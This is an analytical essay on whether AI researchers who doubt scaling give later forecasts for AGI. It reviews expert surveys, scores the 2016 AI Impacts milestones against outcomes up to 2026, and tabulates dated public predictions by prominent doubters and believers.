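The statement about distance is a poor measure of a forecast because it combines an expected date with a view about whether to worry now. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 might think it worth worrying about now, while someone who expects it in 2045 might not. The statement about "existing paradigms" also covers more than scaling. A researcher could agree with it because they think deep learning will lead to AGI with the help of several new training methods, yet reject the view that scaling is enough.

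The "timelines" in Field's survey are respondents' preferences about when "we should build AGI", with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. A safety researcher who expects AGI in three years may well want it never to be built. Reading these answers as forecasts would make some of the people with the earliest expectations look like those with the latest.

Field also ran a small experiment that could have shown whether an argument for fast progress changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, an ordinary WIRED news article, served as a comparison. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but no effect was distinguishable from chance.

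Aschenbrenner's passage is the most relevant, because it describes a scenario in the near future and, judging by readers' comments, extrapolates from past trends. One reader objected that the author had extrapolated "naively from a graph", much as doubters complain about scaling laws. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to reliably detect a modest effect of such arguments. Nobody gave a date before or after reading, so the results cannot show whether an argument about scaling would change a forecast.

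### Surveys that asked for both methods and dates

Müller and Bostrom designed their questionnaire partly to find out whether people who favoured certain approaches to AI would give later dates. They gave the example of people who think AI needs a body. Respondents first chose as many approaches as they liked, from a list of 17, that might contribute most to AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such AI would exist.

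The list included the main ingredients of what later became scaling. About 40% of respondents chose artificial neural networks, 37% chose faster hardware and 36% chose large datasets. Cognitive science was the most popular option, at 48%. If people who favored networks, hardware and data had expected much faster progress than people who favored cognitive science or logic, the comparison should have shown it, because with 170 people a correlation of about 0.15 would be statistically significant.

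The result is still weaker evidence than it looks. Müller and Bostrom did not publish the correlations or say how large one had to be to count as relevant. The answers about approaches also seem unreliable. Eighteen percent of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to such AI, yet only seven people said that it would never have a 50% chance of existing. Unless they skipped the question about dates, at least 23 people gave a year for such AI after apparently saying that no method could help produce it. Some of them must have misread the option or answered carelessly, and careless answers make a real correlation harder to detect.

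A bigger problem is the survey's date. Choosing neural networks in 2012 meant expecting them to contribute, perhaps along with several other approaches, rather than expecting larger networks to be enough. Few people had seriously considered that second view before GPT-3. Opinions about methods did not noticeably predict dates in the survey, but they may have started to once scaling became the main point of disagreement.

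One group in the survey had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as often critical of claims that progress will be easy. A keynote speaker was Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1970s that computers could not do what people do. The median member of this group expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2048, compared with 2050 for 29 of the most-cited authors in AI and 2040 for people at conferences about AGI. The philosophical group gave a later year than the most-cited authors for a 90% chance (2080 compared with 2070), but not for a 50% chance.

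AI Impacts, a research group that runs and collects surveys on the future of AI, describes a smaller study of people at a 2009 conference on AGI in *AGI-09 Survey*. A strong majority thought that "integrative designs", which combine several kinds of component, were more likely to be critical to human-level AI than narrow technical approaches. Their dates were not especially late. Müller and Bostrom report that the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 for passing a Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for Nobel-level research. But only 21 people took part, and most of them agreed about integrative designs, so there were few dissenters to compare them with.

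Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee came closer to asking about scaling itself in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018, 164 people at three AI conferences completed their questionnaire, which asked when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. In the most demanding version, a single, broadly capable system could do 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening within 50 years.

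Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed the same people a graph from OpenAI in which the computation used to train the most notable AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months, and asked how likely the trend was to continue. In the combined forecast, the trend had more than a 75% chance of lasting another ten years. They also asked how much faster AI research would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power, and 51.2% said the rate would at least double.

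Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the data to check whether people who expected computing power to speed up progress a great deal gave earlier dates than those who expected little effect, but they reported the answers about computing power and dates separately. Their statistical model of the dates included people's job, region, gender and conference, but not their views on computing power. The question about unlimited computing power is also an imperfect measure of belief in scaling. Someone who thinks AGI needs a completely new idea might still expect progress to be twice as fast if everyone could test ideas faster.

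The model did show a large difference between conferences. Two of the three, ICML and IJCAI, are major general conferences on machine learning and AI. The third, on human-level AI, combined a conference on AGI, a conference on cognitive architectures inspired by biology, and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Many of its attendees were presumably working on something other than larger neural networks. If doubt about scaling led to later dates, we might expect these attendees to give the latest ones.

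Attendees of the third conference were more optimistic than the others, and also more certain. For the system that could do 99% of tasks, the logarithm of the number of years was 0.774 lower for them than for attendees of the general conferences with the same job, region and gender. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, their forecasts were about 0.46 times as long, or about 23 years instead of 50.

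People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably think it is achievable, whatever method they prefer, so this result is not evidence that doubting scaling leads researchers to give earlier dates. It does show that researchers can prefer other methods and still be far from pessimistic. The model accounted for only about 8% of the variation in dates for the 99% system and 16% for a broad system able to do 90% of tasks.

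### How long would missing ideas take to find?

Interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 give a better idea of how doubts about scaling might be connected to forecast dates. The experts came from machine learning, other parts of computer science, cognitive psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience. They discussed what deep learning would need to match average adults on the cognitive abilities required for economically relevant work, and together listed 40 limitations.

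People who were optimistic about deep learning gave higher probabilities to reaching that level soon. They thought the basic discoveries might already have been made, and much of the remaining progress could come from incremental improvements and more computing power. They also thought skills such as planning and reasoning might emerge as networks grew. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing and scaling was infeasible or too inefficient. The two sides differed largely in how many limitations they saw and how hard they thought each would be to overcome.

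This is some of the clearest support for a link between doubt and late dates, but it comes partly from how the interviewer sorted the answers. The interviewer deliberately did not ask for numerical predictions, then classified arguments as optimistic or pessimistic when analysing the transcripts. If views on both scaling and timing influence whether someone counts as an optimist, optimists will tend by definition to have early dates and favourable views of scaling. The interviewer also chose people for the variety of their arguments, so the interviews cannot show how often the two views go together among researchers in general. Most interviewees were not firmly on either side and spread their confidence over several ways AI might develop.

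Researchers who doubt scaling may disagree about how soon new methods will arrive because they disagree about how many ideas are missing. Someone who thinks one idea is missing might expect it within a few years, while someone who thinks ten are missing, each needing its own breakthrough, should expect to wait much longer. The surveys rarely include a question about the number of missing ideas, so their results don't distinguish between these two views.

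A newer question is whether AI itself could find the missing ideas. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of doubt, on which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the systems that would. Someone who doubts only that current systems can reach AGI can still expect it quite soon, if they think today's methods will produce AI that is good at AI research. Scaling and new methods would then no longer be independent routes to a capability, because progress in scaling would also make new methods arrive sooner.

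For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who used to work at one, nine academics and five others. Most of those at the companies thought steady improvements offered a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

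The interviewees also disagreed about timing, but Field and colleagues did not publish a date for each person, so we cannot tell whether those who saw obstacles gave later dates. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used to compare companies and universities, and nobody measured how well two human coders would agree.

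Field and colleagues mention two other recent interview studies on automating AI research that covered forecasts, one with eight people and one with five. Both are too small to test whether researchers who doubt scaling give later dates. A rank correlation would have to be about 0.74 to reach statistical significance with eight people, and perfect with five.

One answer from the 2025 interviews shows how a view about methods can lead to a date. A researcher at one of the companies cited estimates by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months and would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, which would take about 20 months, until roughly spring 2027. Someone who doubted that the trend would last would need another basis for a date.

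A PhD student in the same study doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field. The student argued that such ideas are too hard to judge, even for experts with decades of experience. But the student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within the next one or two years. Because the doubt and the early date concerned different kinds of research, a survey would have to ask about both to record the student's views correctly.

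## What do the large surveys of AI researchers add?

AI Impacts ran the largest surveys of AI researchers' forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and collected 3,868 responses. The surveys show how the field's aggregate forecast changed over seven years. The 2016 survey also included 32 narrow milestones, and the forecast dates for most of them have now passed. AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they thought scaling would be enough, so the published results cannot show whether researchers who doubted scaling gave later dates.

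### Who answered, and how the answers became one date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey. It was sent to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 responded (about 21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the later surveys. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers with papers at the same two conferences, and 738 responded (17%). In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). None of the six venues specializes in NLP, so researchers who answered the 2022 NLP survey would be included only if they had also published at one of these six.

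Each respondent who forecast a milestone gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them named the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, using the gamma distribution, a standard model of waiting times. It then averaged the curves:

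F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone will be feasible within t years. The aggregate 50% date is the year in which F reaches 0.5.

An average like this can hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave a milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%, the same as if everyone had said 50%. Researchers who believe in scaling and those who doubt it could therefore be decades apart, and the published date would not show it.

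The surveys had two measures of general human-level ability. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
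| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, mentions a fourth survey in 2024 with results "coming soon".

### How far wording moves the dates

In 2023, the aggregate forecast date for FAOL was 69 years later than the date for HLMI, and the gap was even larger in 2016 and 2022. Yet the two are nearly the same event, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

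Grace and colleagues could not explain why respondents predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than full automation of labor (FAOL). Before answering the FAOL question, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have led to earlier dates for HLMI. The gap was extreme in one result from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), where the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

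Forecasts also depend on whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. For narrow milestones, the direction of the effect varies. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts, compared the wordings for ten such milestones and found that fixing the years gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

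AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered while they worked in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for the aggregate HLMI forecast and 93 for FAOL. This suggests that the very late FAOL dates did not come from what researchers had seen in their own work, although a projection for one research area is not a forecast for all tasks.

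These effects make it hard to say how slow the field's forecasts really were. Even a gap of 10 or 15 years between doubters and believers would be smaller than the 17-year gap that a change of wording produced in 2023.

### Which researchers gave later dates?

In 2016, forecasts differed most clearly by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. In Grace and colleagues' regression, which adjusted for seniority, citations, gender and question wording, North Americans' forecasts were nearly three times as long as those of Asian respondents and about 1.7 times as long as Europeans'. By 2023 the difference had shrunk, and respondents from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

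Beliefs about scaling do not obviously explain the regional differences in forecasts. In the 2022 NLP survey, respondents in the United States were about twice as likely as those in Europe to think that a model trained only on text could understand language. If such beliefs had led to early forecasts, Americans should have given earlier dates than Europeans, but in 2016 North Americans gave later ones. The comparison is rough because the surveys were six years apart, and one recorded where people worked and the other where they had studied.

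Seniority and citation counts did not predict when respondents expected HLMI in 2016 or 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also looked up whether people in random samples of respondents and non-respondents worked in industry or academia. They report that most such characteristics had no significant association with respondents' HLMI forecasts, and they single out only region as making a difference. The sample had 369 respondents, not all of whom answered the HLMI question, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference.

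The published results are not broken down by subfield, although respondents named the area in which they had worked longest. The closest substitute is a comparison between conferences. The HLMI date given by people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by only about three months from the date given by people who had published only at the four venues added in 2023. Two of those venues, AAAI and IJCAI, cover AI in general, including symbolic methods, so the comparison might have shown a larger difference if researchers outside mainstream machine learning doubted scaling more and therefore expected slower progress. But the test is weak because each venue contains a mixture of views.

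### Did respondents credit hardware or ideas?

The survey questions that came closest to measuring belief in scaling were about what had driven progress. In 2016, AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if it had fallen by only a factor of 5. Four similar questions were each about halving one other factor: progress in algorithms, effort on training data, funding or researcher effort. Each respondent saw three of the five questions.

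| Input reduced over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Fall in hardware cost | 50% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Effort on training data | 40% |
| Funding | 40% |
| Researcher effort | 30% |

The typical respondent thus gave cheaper computing as much credit as better algorithms, four years before GPT-3. In 2023, respondents thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, report that algorithms and researcher effort had the smallest estimated effects, but that the estimates for all five inputs were fairly close. This counts against the idea that researchers saw cheap computing as the dominant cause of progress. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and some of them probably misunderstood the question.

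These answers are an imperfect measure of doubt about scaling because they concern the past. A researcher could think that computing power produced half of the last decade's progress and still expect those gains to run out before machines can reason. Someone who credits algorithms for most past progress could also think that the remaining work is mainly scaling up.

Some respondents expressed more direct scepticism in answers to a free-text question. In 2016, 74 people described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. Thirteen said people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate, and nine said the same about general or open-ended abilities. Only two said people overestimate the distance. These answers show that some respondents thought AGI was distant, but not whether they thought so because of a view about methods.

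None of the published analyses relates respondents' answers about hardware, data and algorithms to their forecast dates. The 2016 survey is too small to test this relationship precisely. Sixty-four people answered the hardware question, and about three-quarters of all respondents got the HLMI question, so perhaps 47 answered both. With 47 people, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.29 to be statistically significant.

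The 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many respondents, and its full anonymized responses are public, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The AI Impacts blog also lists a December 2024 reanalysis with open-source code. Anyone could therefore check whether respondents who thought computing power mattered most gave earlier dates. They would need to analyze the two wordings separately, since wording alone doubled the forecast time to HLMI. A correlation would be indirect evidence, but from the largest sample available.

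### How the forecasts changed

The aggregate date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 appeared in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, while the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. Both shifts were statistically significant among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities wording. The wider range of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the shifts, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample that year.

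Forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 of the forecasts had moved later, even though researchers' forecast for machines doing everything had moved earlier over the same period.

The AI Impacts surveys drew a new sample each time, so they cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019. They invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 took part. These new respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, close to the 2016 result.

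Zhang and colleagues also surveyed again some of the people who had answered in 2016. That group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Across the survey, forecasts for several near-term milestones had become more optimistic, but there was no sign in the repeat responses that three years of progress had brought individuals' long-range dates forward. These responses predate GPT-3, so they don't show how the same people would have reacted to the strongest evidence for scaling.

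### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones can be compared with outcomes. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to achieve it in less than a year. Levermore scored the median forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a feasible milestone could still take up to a year to achieve, he checked whether the milestones that respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years had been publicly achieved by 2023.

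He estimated that the forecasts implied about nine milestones should have been feasible, and he judged that ten were. He put the true number between 7 and 15 with 90% confidence, because many of the verdicts were debatable and labs might have had unpublished results. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50% chance. The score would have been about 0.27 if respondents had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

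As of early 2023, machine learning researchers' forecasts for narrow tasks had not been too slow overall. Any account of the field's underprediction has to fit this result. Their score of 0.21 is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each of the 32 a 31% chance, would have scored the same.

Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. We can estimate the size of the difference by drawing straight lines between the dates when each milestone's forecast probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and reading off the probability at five and a half years.

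| Kind of milestone | Number | Expected by early 2023 | Reached, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and code | 13 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Games and robotics | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Images, mathematics, music and other | 9 | 2.1 | 3 |

AI had reached twice as many language milestones as the forecasts implied, but only a quarter as many games and robotics milestones. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total. For the language milestones alone, the estimated probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance.

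Some of Levermore's verdicts probably understate the difference. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he judged that AI could not yet write the high-school history essay or translate as well as a fluent amateur.

### The milestones in 2026

The median respondent gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by June 2026, ten years after the survey. The table covers six of those 28, two mathematical milestones with much later forecast dates, and one occupation from the same survey.

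| Milestone | Median 50% date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Reached by 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | Partly reached |
| Write a high-grade history essay for school | 2023 | Reached in 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Explain moves in computer games clearly | 2026 | Reached by 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
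| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | Not publicly shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | Not clearly shown |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | Probably reached in 2026 |
| Fully automate truck driving | 2026 | Not reached |

The largest error was in the forecast for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The median respondent expected AI to need 35 years to match the best entrants, and those asked how likely this was within a set number of years gave it a 5% chance within ten. In November 2025, a little over nine years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. Respondents in 2023 had shortened their forecast to ten years or less,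 but the result came only about two years later.

Forecasts for research mathematics also look too late. In 2023 the aggregate forecast put a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. Experts in another survey were still divided in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*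 (2026). The proof does not strictly meet the survey milestone, which required AI to work without further human input. By Alpöge's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The 2016 milestone on publishable theorems also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

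The median forecast for the school essay was seven years, which ended in mid-2023, and it was almost exactly right. In March 2023, a few weeks after Levermore's scoring, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on an advanced high-school exam in US history that includes essays.

Results for physical tasks are mixed. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, according to the Associated Press, several minutes faster than the men's world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has. It is less clear whether robots have reached the laundry milestone. The company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot folding clothes in 2024, but that does not show that a robot can fold whatever clothes it is given as fast as a shop employee. Fortune reported in November 2026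 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but California had just barred them from freeways. Full automation of truck driving would require machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

The game milestones show a weakness in the scoring. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft 2 players, but it did not work from video of the screen alone, as the milestone requires. Labs then turned much of their attention to language models. The milestone may have been feasible, in the survey's sense, for years without anyone making the effort to reach it.

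### Is this what doubt about language models would look like?

Researchers who thought that neural networks could not learn language from text should have underestimated progress in language in particular. The results up to 2023 fit that, but they also fit other explanations. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened. Respondents who expected recent successes to continue would have been too optimistic about games and too cautious about text, whatever they thought about scaling. The later shift of money and staff towards language models would also have sped up progress on the language milestones and slowed it on the games milestones.

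Large language models improved question answering, coding and explanation together, so the 13 language milestones are not independent tests, and one unforeseen development could account for most of those that were reached early. Respondents were also not pessimistic about every language task. The median respondent expected AI to answer simple factual questions better than an expert within five years, handle telephone banking within six, and translate as well as a fluent amateur within seven.

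The Putnam result fits better with doubt about reasoning than with doubt about language. Respondents expected AI to write good school essays 28 years before it matched the best young mathematicians, but the actual gap was less than three years. They might well have predicted a long gap because they thought that reasoning needs symbols or other new methods, or only because people find the Putnam much harder than a history essay. The survey did not record which reason they had.

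Experts still underpredicted progress in coding after ChatGPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Language models were already the leading method for writing code by then, so a forecaster could expect them to keep improving and still predict this score years too late.

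## What did prominent doubters and believers predict in public?

A few prominent people with known views on scaling made public forecasts whose dates have since passed. The doubters underestimated what AI would do with language and pictures, but they were right about driverless cars, household robots and the most extreme date for AGI. The believers' forecasts were more often too early than too late.

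A prediction counts here if the person made it before anyone knew the outcome, if it includes a date or a task that someone can check, and if the person had by then taken a public position on scaling (or, before GPT-3, on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers). These conditions exclude some famous remarks from both sides. Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", which doesn't count because "soon" is not a date. Dario Amodei said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". He also warned, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) mentions in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Neither remark counts, because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

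| Person | View | Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Doubter | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 2018 | 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
| Brooks | Doubter | No robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | 2018 | 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
| Brooks | Doubter | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2018 | 2023–27 | Disputed |
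| Brooks | Doubter | Conversational agents with long-term context in use | 2018 | 2025 | Too early, in his own judgement |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Doubter | No text-trained model will know that an object moves with the table under it | 2022 | No date | Wrong by 2023 |
| "Vitor", a blog reader | Doubter | Image generators will fail at least three of five set prompts | 2022 | June 2025 | Wrong |
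| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Doubter | No AGI by 2029 | 2022 | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus | Doubter | No AI smarter than any one human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus | Doubter | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten set tasks | 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Marcus | Doubter | Errors in combining the parts of a picture will still be easy to find | 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Believer | AGI, with 2025 the likeliest year and 2028 the average | 2011 | About 2028 | Open |
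| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | Believer in neural networks | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Missed at five years, disputed at ten |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | Believer | Image generators will get at least three of the five prompts right | 2022 | June 2025 | Right |
| Alexander | Believer | A bigger but otherwise similar image generator will solve such problems | 2022 | 2023–24 | Wrong |
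| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | Believer | AI smarter than any one human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Believer | AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Too early for most of the industry |

### Cars, robots and jobs

Brooks published his list on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. In most entries he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He explained at the time that he considered a technology a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and that adoption takes longer than people expect even after a demonstration. One of his examples was IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet. Engineers had defined it by 1996, but at the end of 2017 it carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

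Brooks's caution about self-driving cars has held up. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared 18 months early that his fifty-city prediction would prove correct. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He was just as confident in his prediction about robots for elderly people, because nobody had shown one that could reliably do even one task, such as helping someone out of bed.

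He scores some predictions less strictly than others. He let Waymo's cars count towards the fifty cities even though remote staff can give them instructions. But he still lists as open his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. If Waymo's cars count there too, he was too pessimistic by at least six years.

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so Brooks will be right about robots for elderly people whether they arrive in 2029 or 2090. His good record therefore shows that he was seldom too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that his dates were close. He now calls several of them much too optimistic.

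His view of deep learning probably did not produce these dates, either. He was equally cautious about electric cars, which he said would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. A general belief that new technology spreads slowly would explain both predictions.

Hinton made the opposite error in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

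Employment is an imperfect test of Hinton's prediction because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about performance from his advice about training. The advice was clearly bad. The prediction had not come true after five years, and people still dispute whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists in general. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. That is consistent with his prediction about performance, but it does not justify his advice, which covered the whole profession.

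In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but it had not come true for software as a whole.

### Language and pictures

Doubters' predictions were less accurate here. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun argued that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later, and Aschenbrenner (2024) cites the claim as a sceptic's failed prediction in *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very fast progress.

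Marcus published many similar examples, though without dates. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 sentences to complete, and one completion gave the total of two trophies plus another as five. He concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) tried nine of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged that it got between five and seven right. He then gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and scored it 4.5 out of 6. Some of the remaining errors depended on wording. The model wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, but when Alexander asked directly about such a person's first language, the answer was English.

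That essay also explains the bet with Vitor, which concerned DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in 2022. It could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when the prompt asked for lipstick on the fox, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would take an internal model of the world and was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected a somewhat better language model to fix most of it. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, at least three of the prompts had each produced at least one image that was right in every detail.

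| Date | System | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, with no outside evaluation |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander clearly won the bet, as he reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), but he had been too optimistic. He first wrote that he expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research", and then that a much bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 would solve them all in a year or two. DALL-E 3 came out on that schedule but got only two prompts right. Prediction market users had put the chance that an AI would win him the bet by the end of 2023 at 62%. In 2022, Vitor pointed out that Alexander had already been wrong about scaling once, because he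 had expected language models to have 100 trillion parameters by then.

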